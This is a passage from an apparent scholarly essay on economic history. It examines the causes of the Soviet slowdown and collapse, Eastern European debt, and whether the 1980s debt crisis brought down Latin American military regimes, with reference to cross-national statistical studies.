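| 1950–59 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
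| 1960–69 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 1970–79 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 1980–87 | 1.4 | 4.0 | −0.2 | 1.1 |

The same figures for output and capital fit two explanations. Either technical progress faded away, or it stayed steady while each new machine added less to output. Easterly and Fischer preferred the second explanation, in which the Soviet economy had difficulty substituting capital for labor. They argued that Japan and South Korea had relied on new capital just as heavily but could substitute it for labor more easily. In an earlier version of the paper, Easterly and Fischer (1994) asked whether central planning itself caused the Soviet difficulty with substitution.

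### The error in the study

In *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, Beare (2008) found a simple error in this work that substantially changed the results. Easterly and Fischer had meant to let technical progress run at a different rate in each decade, but their formula made the level of technology jump whenever the rate changed, as Saul (2017) explains in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*.

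Suppose technology improves by 3 percent a year in the 1950s and 1 percent a year in the 1960s. By 1960, it should be 34 percent above its 1950 level, and it should rise more slowly after that. A formula that applies the new rate to all the years since 1950 puts it only 10 percent above, which amounts to a sudden drop of 18 percent. Soviet output never fell like that, so the formula could fit the data only if the rates were almost equal in every decade, and hard substitution then had to account for the slowdown.

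Correcting the error raised the estimated elasticity from 0.37 to 0.75. In the corrected estimates, technical progress slowed from 2.9 percent a year in the 1950s to 1.35 percent in the 1960s, 0.61 percent in the 1970s and −0.14 percent in the 1980s. The margins of error also became much larger. Simon reports in *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition* that Beare concluded that technical change was slowing but that the data were almost useless for estimating the elasticity.

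In *Reply to Brendan Beare*, Easterly and Fischer (2008) accepted the criticism but still found hard substitution in a modified version of their model. Saul reports that technical progress declines strongly in that version too. Saul also reran the original model with different output and labor figures from the Conference Board, an American research organization, and got an elasticity of 0.69. The claim that technical progress held steady therefore no longer holds, and the elasticity remains uncertain. The "worst in the world" result is unaffected because it came from the separate comparison between countries.

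The correction matters for the debate about planning. If technical progress was fading, the Soviet Union had trouble finding and spreading new methods, as one would expect from Kirzner's account of discovery.

### Old machines and unfinished buildings

Part of the trouble was that Soviet planners kept old machines running and built new plants alongside them. In the 1980s Soviet industry scrapped 2 to 3 percent of its capital each year, compared with 4 to 5 percent in American manufacturing. Popov blames production targets, because replacing worn-out equipment meant stopping work and perhaps missing the target, whereas a new plant would add output without interruption. But there were too few workers for the new plants. By the late 1980s about a quarter of industrial capital had nobody to operate it, and machine-building plants had 63 workers for every 100 machines.

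In *Technical change and the postwar slowdown in Soviet economic growth*, Kukić (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by estimating the efficiency of labor and capital separately. Labor became more efficient for most of the postwar period, but capital became less efficient, mainly because of buildings and other structures. Kukić hypothesizes that labor shortages and poor investment policy left many of these structures unfinished and idle.

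Planners had the facts in this case. Popov's figures for the average age of equipment, 8.3 years in 1970 and 10.3 in 1989, come from official Soviet yearbooks. A computer with those yearbooks could have recommended replacing more machines, but planners under pressure to raise the current year's output would have had the same reason as before to delay.

### Factories that wasted little

Several studies found surprisingly little of the waste that Mises's argument implies, in which planners without market prices often send materials to the wrong places. As the blog Nintil recounts, the economist Peter Murrell reviewed research that applied the same methods to socialist and capitalist firms. One study found that capitalist firms produced 90 percent of what their technology allowed, and another, using the same method, found 93 percent for Soviet firms. Other studies estimated how much the Soviet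 Union would gain by moving workers and machines to where they would produce the most. The estimates included 1.5, 2 and 3 to 4 percent of total output, and the highest was 10 percent.

Studies of how well firms used their technology usually compared Soviet factories only with the best Soviet ones. In a study of cotton refining, most plants came close to the best one, but all of them may have been far behind plants in the West. In 1990 the economist Robert Whitesell argued that resources seemed well allocated because the economy was stagnant. When methods rarely change, managers have years to learn them and planners can repeat what worked before, whereas some firms are always behind when new methods keep arriving. Mises had made a similar exception for an unchanging economy.

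New methods spread slowly in Soviet industry, including steelmaking. In 1970 the Soviet Union, Italy and the United States made similar shares of their steel by continuous casting, a newer process. Over the next ten years the Italian share grew 12.5 times, the American share five times and the Soviet share 2.75 times.

These studies suggest a limit to what better calculation could have done. If perfect allocation had raised Soviet output by 4 percent, the one-time gain would have equaled about two years' growth at the rate the CIA estimated for the early 1980s. Growing faster year after year would have required more innovation and better incentives. *New Russian Economic History* (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, 2022) surveys research that traces both the slowdown and the collapse to the command economy's inability to give individuals incentives.

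### Grain, oil and foreign loans

A government can survive slow growth for a long time if it can still pay for what it needs, but Gaidar argues that the Soviet government eventually could not pay for bread.

In his account, the trouble began when Stalin seized the peasants' land and grain, which did lasting damage to farming. In the 1950s the government ploughed up large areas of new land, and harvests improved for about a decade. But from the 1960s until the late 1980s, the state could not collect more than about 65 million tons of grain a year, while the cities gained 80 million people. In 1963 it spent a third of its gold reserves on 12 million tons of imported grain. Russia had been the world's largest grain exporter before the First World War, and the Soviet Union became the largest importer.

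Japan also imported much of its food, but it could pay by exporting manufactured goods. Few foreigners wanted Soviet machinery, so the Soviet government paid with oil. Geologists had found huge fields in western Siberia, where production rose twelvefold between 1970 and 1982. Gaidar describes how the prime minister, Aleksei Kosygin, used to call the head of the Siberian oil enterprise to ask for three million tons above the plan because the bread situation was awful. By 1975 new wells were yielding less, but a steep rise in world oil prices had made up for it.

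Soviet output per person fell in 1979 and 1980 and barely grew in 1981, when oil was expensive, so cheap oil cannot explain the stagnation. Oil income delayed the financial consequences of a weak economy.

On September 13, 1985, Saudi Arabia's oil minister announced that the kingdom would no longer protect the price of oil. Saudi production rose fourfold within six months and the price collapsed. Gaidar estimated that this cost the Soviet Union about $20 billion a year. The government borrowed to cover the loss because each alternative carried political risks. If it had made eastern Europe pay for oil in hard currency, it would have risked losing control of the region. Cutting food imports by the same amount would have meant rationing as severe as in wartime. Deep cuts to military industry would have angered regional leaders and managers, since many cities had no other employer.

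In 1989 the Soviet Union tried to assemble a loan from 300 banks, but only five were willing to take part. It then had to seek loans from Western governments, which attached political conditions. Gaidar says Gorbachev needed at least $100 billion and could not have obtained it if Soviet troops had crushed the opposition in Poland. When Soviet forces tried to regain control of the Baltic republics in January 1991, Western governments let him know that he would not get the money. That November, the Soviet foreign trade bank reported that it had run out of hard currency.

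### What American analysts expected in 1986

The CIA's *USSR* (1986), a declassified assessment, supports the early steps in this account, but not the amounts. Its analysts expected oil and gas earnings to fall by as much as $6–7 billion in 1986, about a third of Gaidar's $20 billion. All Soviet hard-currency exports earned only $27 billion in 1985, so a $20 billion loss would have been nearly three-quarters of the total. Gaidar's figure looks too high, unless it includes something other than lost hard currency.

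Even the smaller loss was serious. The analysts expected the Soviet Union's capacity to import from the West to fall by a third, from $27 billion in 1984 to an average of $18 billion a year for the rest of the decade. Oil prices were one reason. Soviet oil production had also fallen for two years in a row, and the dollar was losing value, which hurt a country that earned mostly dollars and paid for most of its imports in other currencies.

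But the analysts did not foresee a collapse. Trade was a small part of the Soviet economy, and Western equipment made up only about a tenth of its investment in machinery. The country had an excellent credit rating and an estimated 2,800 tons of gold. The analysts even thought it could keep its imports near the 1984 level if it took "draconian" steps to keep up oil production, use less oil at home and send less to its allies. Gaidar may be right that no Soviet leader would have dared to take these steps, but that is a political judgment.

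The CIA also misjudged the politics. It predicted that Moscow would not keep borrowing heavily, because it did not want to depend on Western banks, and would not make real political or security concessions in return for credit. Over the next few years, Soviet leaders borrowed heavily and made such concessions. The hard-currency shortage limited their options, but well-informed observers who knew about it could still expect them to choose differently.

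### Debts in Poland, Hungary and East Germany

Several eastern European governments had become dependent on Western lenders much earlier. In the 1970s they borrowed to buy Western technology and consumer goods, hoping to repay the loans by exporting more. By 1989 Poland owed about $40 billion in hard currency, or roughly $1,000 per person, and Hungary owed about $20 billion, or roughly $2,000 per person.

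*Why did socialist economies fail?* (Vonyó and Klein, 2019) examines Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Oil became more expensive for their energy-intensive industries, and Western countries raised interest rates to fight inflation, which made old loans costlier to refinance. The governments imported and borrowed less, and they cut investment in machinery to try to protect consumers. Without new machinery, factories could neither modernize nor create many jobs.

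Vonyó and Klein produced new investment figures for the three countries because the official ones were too high. They found that the combined input of capital and labor shrank in Hungary and Poland after 1980. Productivity growth also slowed, but much less than earlier studies had suggested. In this respect the region resembled indebted developing countries more than the Soviet Union, which had invested heavily and got little return. Better planning might have helped Hungary use its machines, but would not have lowered the interest on its debts.

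Vonyó and Klein argue that austerity also provoked public discontent and undermined communism's claim to deliver prosperity. In Poland, higher meat prices in 1980 set off the strikes that gave rise to Solidarity, an independent trade union that soon had millions of members. The government banned the union, but in 1989, with the economy in crisis again, it negotiated with Solidarity's leaders and agreed to partly free elections.

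East Germany hid its problem better. At the end of October 1989 Gerhard Schürer, the head of the state planning commission, gave the party leadership a secret report on the country's finances. It put the hard-currency debt at 49 billion valuta marks, the accounting unit for Western trade, or about $26 billion. The debt had been 2 billion valuta marks in 1970. The report warned that just to stop the debt from growing, the government would have to lower living standards by 25 to 30 percent in 1990, which would make the country ungovernable. Egon Krenz, the new party leader, told Gorbachev about the debt in Moscow on November 1, eight days before the Berlin Wall opened, but did not get a bailout.

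The timing of the report weakens the case that debt brought down East Germany. By the time the leadership discussed it, tens of thousands of people had already left through Hungary and huge crowds were marching in Leipzig. The protesters had not seen the report, so it could have affected only the rulers, by convincing them that they had no money to buy back support. It was also too pessimistic, which meant that even East Germany's top leaders were making decisions with badly wrong figures. West Germany's central bank later put the net debt at about 20 billion valuta marks, because East Germany had foreign assets that the report did not count.

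Romania, by contrast, had repaid almost all of its foreign debt by early 1989. Its dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, did this by exporting food and rationing heat and electricity at home, which left people cold and hungry. Repaying the debt did not save his government, which fell that December.

Debt had weakened several of these governments for a decade, but Soviet troops had always protected them. Gaidar argues that the troops stayed in their barracks in 1989 because Gorbachev needed Western credit. Gorbachev's speech to the United Nations in December 1988 is some evidence against this. He said that every country must be free to choose its own system, and announced that he would withdraw some of the Soviet forces in eastern Europe. The failed attempt to borrow from 300 banks came the following year, so the refusal of that loan cannot have first changed his mind, although he may already have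 been worried about money.

### Did stagnation or reform break the Soviet system?

Several scholars think the Soviet Union of 1985 was stagnant but stable. Stephen Kotkin argues in *Armageddon Averted* (2001) that it could have muddled along for years, but that Gorbachev, sincerely trying to create a more humane socialism, took apart the party machinery that held the country together. Archie Brown's *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996) also emphasizes Gorbachev's own ideas and choices. Brown thinks reform produced the crisis, rather than the other way around. Michael Ellman and Vladimir Kontorovich, who gathered former Soviet officials' recollections in *The Destruction of the Soviet Economic System* (1998), conclude that political decisions after 1985 destroyed an economy that had been working, if badly.

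Harrison agrees that collapse was not inevitable in the early 1980s. Most people lived adequately and had jobs, the budget deficit was about 4 percent of state spending until 1986, and foreign debt was not a worry. Harrison also credits the leaders who followed Brezhnev with stopping the slowdown in 1983 by tightening labor discipline, but the improvement was brief. Output per person grew by 2.2 percent in 1983, 0.4 percent in 1984 and not at all in 1985. Shortages were another sign that the economy was unhealthy, though not about to collapse. Households had built up savings worth about two-thirds of a year's shopping, much of it because they could not find anything to buy.

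The reforms made things worse. From 1988, a new law gave managers more control over wages and spending but left the soft budget constraint in place, and planners could no longer hold costs down by giving orders. Pay rose faster than the supply of goods, and shops emptied. Also in 1988, Gorbachev closed most of the party departments that supervised industry. Their officials had spent much of their time chasing late deliveries. The budget deficit grew, partly because revenue from oil and alcohol was falling.

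The growth figures fit this account fairly well. Output per person grew by 3.1 percent in 1986 and averaged growth of about 1 percent a year or less over the next three years. It fell by 2.9 percent in 1990 and by 15.7 percent in 1991. The long stagnation turned into an economic crisis only after five years of reform, by which time the communist governments of eastern Europe had fallen. By 1991 the republics were withholding taxes and deliveries from Moscow, so political breakdown was causing economic decline as well as resulting from it.

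Gaidar attributes the Soviet collapse mostly to economic failure. He argues that weak farming and machinery that could not be sold abroad made the country dependent on oil, that the fall in oil prices determined when the collapse came, and that the lack of hard currency left both Gorbachev and the officials who tried to overthrow him in August 1991 with nothing to offer. Kotkin, Brown, and Ellman and Kontorovich use stagnation mainly to explain why Soviet leaders wanted reform, and attribute the collapse itself to Gorbachev's decisions.

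Their account seems stronger on the collapse, because the CIA could identify ways to get through the hard-currency shortage and Soviet output kept growing until 1989. Neither slow growth nor cheap oil fully explains the timing of reform. Growth had been weak for a decade under Brezhnev, who responded with much milder changes. Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, six months before the Saudi announcement. But the loss of oil income may have persuaded him to go further after his first, cautious measures disappointed.

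The two accounts also differ on what better planning could have changed. If Gaidar is right, using computers to raise factory output would have helped the Soviet government only if the country also produced more grain or more goods that foreigners would buy. If Kotkin and Brown are right, even modestly faster growth might have mattered more, because it would have weakened the case for reform before anyone had tried it.

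## Latin American military regimes: comparing cases across the debt crisis

The military regimes of Argentina, Brazil, Uruguay and Chile ran market economies, and all went through the debt crisis of the early 1980s. So did Mexico, where a civilian party had governed since 1929. The five governments lost power between 1983 and 2000. If economic collapse had been the main cause of their fall, the hardest-hit governments should have fallen first, and none should have begun to give up power before the collapse.

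### Order, growth and borrowed money

The armed forces took control of Brazil in 1964, of Uruguay and Chile in 1973 and of Argentina in 1976. They promised to end strikes, inflation and left-wing violence, and then to make the economy grow. By the late 1970s they had killed, jailed or exiled most of the guerrillas, along with many people who were not guerrillas. Officers could no longer point to an emergency, so their claim to rule depended more on the economy.

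Brazil had the best record, with its economy growing by about 11 percent a year from 1968 to 1973. Then the price of oil roughly quadrupled, and Brazil imported most of its oil. The government borrowed abroad to keep the economy growing, and loans were easy to get. As Sims and Romero explain in *Latin American Debt Crisis of the 1980s*, oil exporters deposited their earnings in large US banks, which lent the money to Latin America at interest rates barely above inflation. The region's foreign debt rose from $29 billion at the end of 1970 to $159 billion in 1978 and $327 billion in 1982.

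Brazil spent much of the money on dams, steel and other heavy industry. In Argentina, people who feared a devaluation moved their savings into dollars and out of the country, and the government borrowed heavily to replace those dollars, according to PBS. Chile's government borrowed relatively little, as Montiel notes in *Chile 1982*. The country's private banks and companies ran up most of the debt.

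Many of these loans had floating interest rates, so interest payments rose when the US central bank raised rates to stop inflation. The IMF's *The Crisis Erupts* reports that American short-term rates rose from 9.5 percent in August 1979 to more than 16 percent in May 1981. A country that owed $40 billion at these rates and exported $10 billion of goods a year would see its interest bill rise from $3.8 billion to $6.4 billion, or from 38 to 64 percent of its export earnings. It could keep paying only if banks lent it part of the interest, which would increase its debt.

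On August 12, 1982, Mexico's finance minister told American officials and the IMF that Mexico could not make a payment due four days later on its $80 billion debt. Banks then stopped lending to most of the region. By October 1983, according to the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, 27 countries owing $239 billion had renegotiated their bank debts or were doing so. Without new loans, debtors had to pay interest out of export earnings, so they cut imports and spending, and their economies shrank.

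| Country | Fall in output | Average inflation, 1983 | Foreign debt, 1982 | Debt per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 10.5% in 1981–82 | about 340% | about $44 billion | about $1,500 |
| Brazil | about 6% in 1981–83 | about 140% | about $90 billion | about $700 |
| Uruguay | about 16% in 1982–84 | about 50% | about $4 billion | about $1,400 |
| Chile | 14.1% in 1982 alone | about 27% | $17.2 billion | about $1,500 |

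The figure for Argentine output combines falls of 6.2 and 4.6 percent in Dornbusch and de Pablo's yearly series. The figure for Chilean output comes from the Heritage Foundation's *How Chile Successfully Transformed Its Economy*, which also reports that unemployment passed 23 percent and real wages fell by more than 10 percent.

Chile's slump was so steep partly because of its exchange rate. In 1979 the government fixed the peso at 39 to the dollar to bring down inflation. This worked, but it also made the peso overvalued, and the devaluations that followed wrecked the financial system (Caputo and Saravia, *The Monetary and Fiscal History of Chile 1960-2016*, 2018). A company that earned pesos and owed $1,000 needed 39,000 pesos to repay it in early 1982 and more than 70,000 by the end of the year.

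### The bargain between rulers, business and the middle class

Haggard and Kaufman's *The Political Economy of Democratic Transitions* (1995) gives the best-known account of how a debt crisis ends a dictatorship, based on twelve Latin American and Asian countries. They argue that business owners and much of the middle class accept authoritarian rule as long as it brings them growth and protects them from the left. A debt crisis breaks that bargain because the government has less cheap credit and fewer contracts to hand out, and business leaders begin to doubt that it can cope.

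Brower and Carothers (2009) summarize the next steps in *Will the International Economic Crisis Undermine Struggling Democracies?* Some business leaders defect, and opposition movements use the hard times to recruit. Within the government, "softliners" conclude that further repression would do more harm than good, and they try to negotiate their exit. They are more likely to do this if the opposition is moderate, because moderates will probably offer them better terms.

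Haggard and Kaufman also argue that rulers who leave during an economic collapse have less to bargain with than those who leave in good times. This makes it harder for them to win an amnesty, reserved powers or election rules that favor their allies.

### Argentina: recession and a lost war

Argentina's recession began more than a year before Mexico's announcement. General Roberto Viola became president in March 1981, and fellow officers removed him in December. Haggard and colleagues attribute his removal to a wave of strikes and protests in 1982, but General Leopoldo Galtieri had replaced him by then. Viola may have lost his job because of the recession, but the junta remained in charge.

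On March 30, 1982, Argentine unions held one of the largest protests since the coup, and police arrested more than a thousand people. Three days later, troops landed on the Falkland Islands, and crowds cheered Galtieri. Britain retook the islands on June 14. Galtieri fell within days, the navy and air force left the junta, and the army stayed in power only to arrange elections.

Argentina's defeat in the Falklands War probably affected the timing of the regime's fall more than the recession did. A year of recession had led to one general replacing another, but the junta itself broke up because of the ten-week war. The loss of foreign credit cannot have started the collapse, because it followed Mexico's default, two months after the surrender. Chile had a deeper slump but no war, and its dictator stayed in power for another seven years.

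However, the recession may have helped cause the war. Haggard and colleagues say the military invaded to divert popular pressure and reduce tensions between its own factions. If so, the recession indirectly helped end the regime. But the navy's commander, Jorge Anaya, had wanted to take the islands for years and had pressed Galtieri to do it when Galtieri became president. The officers were planning a landing for later in 1982 and brought it forward after a dispute with Britain over South Georgia in March. The protests were probably one motive among several.

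Because of the recession, the generals also could not point to a good economic record after the defeat. Without the war, they might have negotiated a slower exit, as officers did in Brazil and Uruguay. Instead, they left on very poor terms. They granted themselves an amnesty in September 1983, but the new Congress annulled it, and in 1985 a court convicted five of the nine junta members it tried.

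### Brazil and Uruguay: openings that came before the crash

In Brazil, the military began to loosen its rule in 1974, when the economy was growing by about 8 percent a year. The new president, General Ernesto Geisel, relaxed censorship and allowed more open elections. Historians often attribute this to conditions inside the army, where the security services had grown powerful enough to ignore their superiors and Geisel wanted to restore discipline. The strikes that spread to millions of workers between 1978 and 1980 also began while the economy was growing.

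The debt crisis therefore did not start Brazil's opening, but it may have changed how the opening ended. The generals had designed an electoral college that they expected to choose a president from their party. After three bad years for the economy, huge crowds demanded a direct election. Congress narrowly rejected it in April 1984, but leading politicians then broke with the governing party, and the college chose the opposition's Tancredo Neves in January 1985. Haggard and colleagues conclude that the labor movement and its allies took control of the process from the regime.

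*Transitions to Democracy*, which uses Brazil as one of its two cases, treats a collapse in export demand as a trigger that makes a transition likely within one to three years. The sharp fall in Brazil's exports in 1982 fits this timing. But by then the regime had been opening up for eight years and had already allowed the opposition to win important governorships. Without the crisis, the generals would probably still have handed power to a civilian, though perhaps one of their own choosing.

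Uruguay is an even clearer case of a military regime that ran into trouble before the crash. In November 1980 the officers asked voters to approve a constitution that would have given the military a permanent role in government. About 57 percent voted no, although the economy grew about 6 percent that year and the opposition could barely campaign. The officers accepted the result but kept looking for a civilian government they could control.

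Two years later the government stopped supporting the peso, and the economy collapsed. Unions and other groups began mass protests, and a general strike in January 1984 strengthened the opposition in its talks with the military. The officers had wanted to deal only with the traditional parties but agreed to let the left and the unions join the opposition coalition. This is the clearest support for Haggard and Kaufman's argument, because the regime had already lost a vote but lost much of its control over how it left power only after the economy failed.

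### Chile and Mexico: surviving the crash

By Haggard and Kaufman's reasoning, Chile in 1983 should have been the most likely of the military regimes to fall. Output had dropped by a seventh in a year, the state had taken over the largest private banks, and unions and opposition parties led monthly days of protest. Pinochet brought in a conservative politician, Sergio Onofre Jarpa, to talk to the opposition, and gave business owners some of the tariff protection and debt relief they wanted. He also sent thousands of soldiers into Santiago. The protests faded after 1984.

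Business owners had a strong reason not to defect. Ten years earlier, Salvador Allende's socialist government had taken over their factories and land, and part of the opposition still supported armed struggle. Business owners feared the return of the left more than a bad economy under Pinochet. This fits Haggard and Kaufman's point about moderate oppositions, but it also means the size of the slump did not decide the outcome.

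The crisis did have one delayed effect, because the protests let parties that had spent a decade underground or in exile organize again. In 1986 the government discovered a plot to assassinate Pinochet and cracked down hard, after which opposition leaders decided to work within his constitution. They registered voters for the 1988 referendum it required on whether Pinochet should stay for eight more years. The economy grew by about 7 percent that year, but he still lost by about 55 to 43 percent. Many workers had gained little from the recovery, so economic anger may have lost him some votes, but the 1980 constitution had set the referendum's date before the slump.

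Mexico's ruling party, the PRI, survived even longer. It kept the presidency until 2000, although inflation reached about 100 percent a year and output fell by about 4 percent in 1983 and fell again in 1986. The big unions stayed tied to the party throughout. Mexico also replaced its president every six years, so a new one took office less than four months after debt payments stopped, and party politicians who had lost out could wait for the next turn.

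Business owners and the middle class turned against the PRI, as Haggard and Kaufman would expect. After the government took over the private banks in September 1982, many business owners began to support the PAN, a center-right opposition party. Haggard and colleagues list discontent over recurrent economic crises and painful adjustment among the most serious challenges to the PRI, along with quarrels inside the party over patronage. Protests over fraud in the 1988 election led to a new electoral authority in 1990, which became more independent over the next six years. The PRI lost its majority in the lower house in 1997, soon after a second financial crisis, and later lost the presidency in a year of strong growth.

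Smith (1991) argues that the political impact of the debt crisis differed over the short, medium and long term. That is plausible for Chile and Mexico, but it does not settle how long after the crisis a regime's fall can still count as an effect of it. A study of Asia and Latin America by Minxin Pei and David Adesnik, summarized by Brower and Carothers, provides a rough limit. When an economic crisis contributed to a regime change without causing an immediate collapse, the change followed about 18 to 30 months later. The elections that ended military rule in Brazil and Uruguay were held about 26 and 24 months, respectively, after November 1982, when Brazil turned to the IMF and Uruguay stopped supporting the peso. Chile's referendum was held about six years after the crash, and Mexico's change of government came after 18 years.

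### Remmer: a crisis hurts whoever is in office

In 1985 Peru's president, Alan García, told the United Nations that Latin America had to choose between debt and democracy. Many people expected the debt crisis to destroy the region's new democracies, as the Great Depression had destroyed several in the 1930s. The political scientist Karen Remmer argued that economic conditions were only a starting point for explaining political outcomes. Ames, in *Comments*, lists Remmer's other factors as the scope of each country's economic problems, the international political context, and earlier political events and choices. Remmer also observed that the crisis seemed to have sped up the move away from authoritarian rule.

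In *The Political Impact of Economic Crisis in Latin America in the 1980s* (1991), Remmer then studied how the crisis affected elected governments, using 21 competitive elections held between 1982 and 1990. Economic hardship reduced the vote for governing parties and caused large swings between parties, but new democracies generally survived. Brower and Carothers report that her later work on South America from 1944 to 1994 found that democracies weathered economic crises better than authoritarian governments did.

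In 1989, Argentine voters who were angry about the economy could replace their elected government without ending the democratic regime. Prices rose by more than 3,000 percent that year and output fell by about 7 percent, which by most measures was a worse crisis than the one before the Falklands war. President Raúl Alfonsín's party lost the election and he left office five months early, but the constitution stayed in force.

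Haggard and Kaufman explain how a crisis can break up an authoritarian coalition, but Remmer's study of elections suggests that bad times hurt almost any government. Dictatorships are more exposed because people have no routine way to replace their rulers. Mexico partly avoided this problem by replacing its president on schedule, even though the PRI controlled the choice.

### Why officers leave more easily than parties

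*What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (Geddes, 1999) explains the difference between Mexico and its southern neighbors by what rulers lose when they give up power. Officers keep their careers, salaries and status when they return to the barracks, while party politicians lose their jobs and influence when their party loses office. Officers most fear a split in which one part of the armed forces fights another.

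Geddes models this as two simple games. In the military game, officers who prefer the barracks get 5 points if everyone goes back and 4 if everyone rules together. Officers who prefer power get 4 and 5 respectively, but −20 if they try to hold power alone and fail. In the party game, the two factions get 8 and 10 points if they govern together and 0 if both are out of office. When everyone leaves power together, the officers who prefer to rule therefore lose 1 point, while the party factions lose all their points.

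A recession can be enough to make officers give up power, because they quarrel about how to respond and would rather withdraw than split. Parties have more reason to stay united. In Geddes's data, income per person had grown by an average of 0.4 percent in the year before a military regime fell, but had dropped by about 4 percent in the year before a single-party regime fell. Mexico's income per person dropped by more than 4 percent in 1983, and the PRI stayed in power for another 17 years. Pei and Adesnik found a similar pattern. Half of the 34 crises in military regimes and restricted democracies brought down the regime, but none of the ten crises in one-party regimes did.

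According to Geddes, 35 percent of military regimes ended in an average five-year period after 1945. From 1980 to 1984, six of eleven ended, compared with about four expected at the average rate. If each regime's risk had stayed at 35 percent, there would still have been about a 15 percent chance of six or more ending. The debt crisis may well have brought down a few more regimes, but there are too few cases to prove it.

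Chile also fits Geddes's theory, though less neatly. Officers chose Pinochet to lead the 1973 junta partly because he seemed unambitious, but he then concentrated power in his own hands. Geddes places his government between military and personal rule. Pinochet faced no strong rival group of generals, so there were fewer divisions for the 1982 slump to widen. Divisions did matter on the night of the 1988 referendum, when the air force commander told reporters that Pinochet had lost and the other members of the junta refused to give Pinochet emergency powers.

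### Human rights pressure and American policy

Foreign governments and human rights groups also put pressure on these regimes, but the timing of that pressure doesn't match their fall very well. President Jimmy Carter cut military aid to Argentina and Uruguay from 1977 because of torture and disappearances. Brazil's generals, annoyed by American criticism, gave up US military aid themselves. All four regimes survived Carter's presidency. Ronald Reagan was friendlier to them from 1981, and three of the four fell while he was in office. None of the three is among the cases in which Haggard and colleagues say foreign pressure might have been decisive.

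The United States had more influence in Chile. In Reagan's second term, his administration began to press for a return to democracy, and a foundation funded by the American government helped pay for voter registration. Days before the referendum, American officials warned publicly that Pinochet might cancel or disrupt it. These efforts may have helped make the vote fair, but they cannot explain why he lost.

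Human rights groups probably had more effect on how the regimes ended than on when. In Argentina, the Mothers of the Plaza de Mayo had marched since 1977 to demand news of their missing children, and defeat in the Falklands made it much harder for the army to ignore them. The prospect of trials gave officers elsewhere a reason to stay in power until they had guarantees against prosecution, so human rights pressure may have delayed some exits.

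### Timing, terms and cause

| Country | First major step toward exit | Economy at that point | New government takes office | Economy in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Junta breaks up, June 1982 | Recession | December 1983 | Weak recovery |
| Brazil | Opening from above, 1974 | Fast growth | March 1985 | Fast growth |
| Uruguay | Lost referendum, November 1980 | Fast growth | March 1985 | Weak recovery |
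| Chile | Lost referendum, October 1988 | Fast growth | March 1990 | Moderate growth |
| Mexico | Electoral reform, 1990 | Growth | December 2000 | Fast growth |

Only Argentina's government took its first major step toward civilian rule during a recession, and its defeat in the Falklands War was the more immediate cause. The debt crisis therefore cannot explain why most of these governments began to give up power. It better explains what happened next in Uruguay and Brazil, where rulers who had already begun the transition could no longer choose who would succeed them.

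The terms on which the militaries left power fit Haggard and Kaufman's argument better than the timing does. Argentina's generals left after a recession and a lost war, and won almost no concessions. Uruguay's generals also left during a slump, but they had not lost a war. They kept their most popular opponent, Wilson Ferreira, out of the election, and in 1986 the new parliament shielded officers from prosecution. Brazil's military kept its 1979 amnesty and several cabinet posts. In Chile, Pinochet left during an economic boom and remained head of the army until 1998, with appointed senators to protect his constitution.

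But the economy was not the only difference between them. Geddes describes Felipe Agüero's argument that the militaries in Chile and Brazil got better terms because they had governed more effectively, while Argentina's got poor terms because it had been defeated and disgraced. Effective governments also tend to have better economies, so four cases are too few to separate these explanations. Geddes adds that guarantees often mattered only briefly, and noted in 1999 that no new democracy had prosecuted more than a few people. However, Argentine courts have convicted more than a thousand people since the mid-2000s, and Chilean courts have convicted hundreds despite the guarantees that Pinochet obtained.

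The comparison supports only the weak claim that economic failure makes an autocracy more likely to fall. Chile's dictator survived one of the deepest slumps, while Brazil's generals lost control within three years even though their slump was the mildest of the four. The effect of the crisis depended on whether officers were already divided or looking for a way out, whether business owners feared the opposition more than the recession, and whether the rulers had a party that could hold its supporters together.

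## Cross-national statistics and natural experiments

With data on a hundred or more countries instead of five, researchers can estimate the average effect of economic failure, though they know much less about each case.

### What the correlations show

*Modernization: Theories and Facts* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) compared 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. It found that income per person was a good predictor of whether a democracy would last, but a poor predictor of when a dictatorship would become one. So if stagnation brings down dictatorships, it probably does so by disappointing people or emptying the treasury, not simply by keeping the country poor.

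Changes in income seem to matter more. *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) finds that economic crises made dictatorships since 1946 more likely to break down, but that ruling parties with wide networks helped them survive. The type of regime also matters, apart from the economy. *Exit During Crisis* (Wright, 2010) covers up to 122 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2002. Under similar economic conditions, the odds of democratization were about four times as high for military regimes as for personal dictatorships, and about a quarter as high for single-party regimes as for personal dictatorships.

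Pei and Adesnik simply counted what followed 93 economic crises in Asia and Latin America. Among military regimes and restricted democracies, half the crises ended the regime. But military regimes usually fell at a rate of 13 percent a year, so roughly 29 percent would have fallen within 30 months anyway, and the crises probably brought down fewer regimes than the raw count suggests. One-party regimes survived all ten of their crises, but this is weaker evidence of resilience than it seems, because even if each crisis had a one in four chance of ending the regime, there would be a 6 percent chance of seeing no breakdowns. Pei and Adesnik also found that severe crises were no more likely to end a regime than mild ones, which is some evidence against a purely economic explanation.

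*A Two-Step Theory and Test of Democratic Waves* (Houle, Kayser and Xiang, 2014) cites a study by Jay Ulfelder of 43 episodes in which autocracies opened up. An economic crisis was the main immediate cause in 33 of them. But a list of openings can't show how likely a crisis is to lead to one, because it leaves out the crises that didn't.

### Why a correlation can mislead

When a recession comes before the fall of a regime in the statistics, the expectation of that fall may have caused the recession. If people expect a coup next year, investors may move their money abroad and firms may stop hiring, so the economy shrinks before the coup happens.

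The bias can also run the other way. If people expect a better government to replace a corrupt dictatorship, they may invest more, and income may rise just before the regime falls. A war or the loss of a foreign patron can damage both the economy and the government, even if the two don't damage each other.

Researchers can reduce the problem by using growth from earlier years. Houle and colleagues average growth over the previous three years, and Wright uses the previous two. This helps only if people don't expect the political trouble that far ahead. A better solution is to find a change in income that politics could not have caused, such as a loss from drought.

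### Why a temporary drought might lead to lasting change

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that a bad year opens a "window of opportunity" for citizens, because people who have little work or income lose less by protesting. *Do output contractions trigger democratic change?* (Burke and Leigh, 2010) uses a model in which citizens weigh what they would gain from democracy against what they would lose if a protest failed.

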